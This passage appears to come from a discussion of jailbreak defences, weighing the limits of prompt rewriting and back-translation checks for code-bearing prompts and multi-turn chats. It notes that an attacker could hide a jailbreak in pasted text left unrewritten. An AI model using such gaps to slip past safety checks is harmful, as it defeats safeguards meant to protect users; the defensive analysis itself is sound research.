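Rewriting a prompt that contains code can change a name or drop a bracket, which can alter the whole program. A defender could rewrite only the user's instructions and leave pasted code or documents alone, but an attacker could then put the jailbreak in the pasted text.

Conversations are also a problem for checks. If the user asks "Which of those is better?" and the model replies "The second one", a reconstruction model can't infer the question from the answer alone. It would need the earlier messages, including any the attacker wrote, which would make back-translation less isolated from the attacker's wording.
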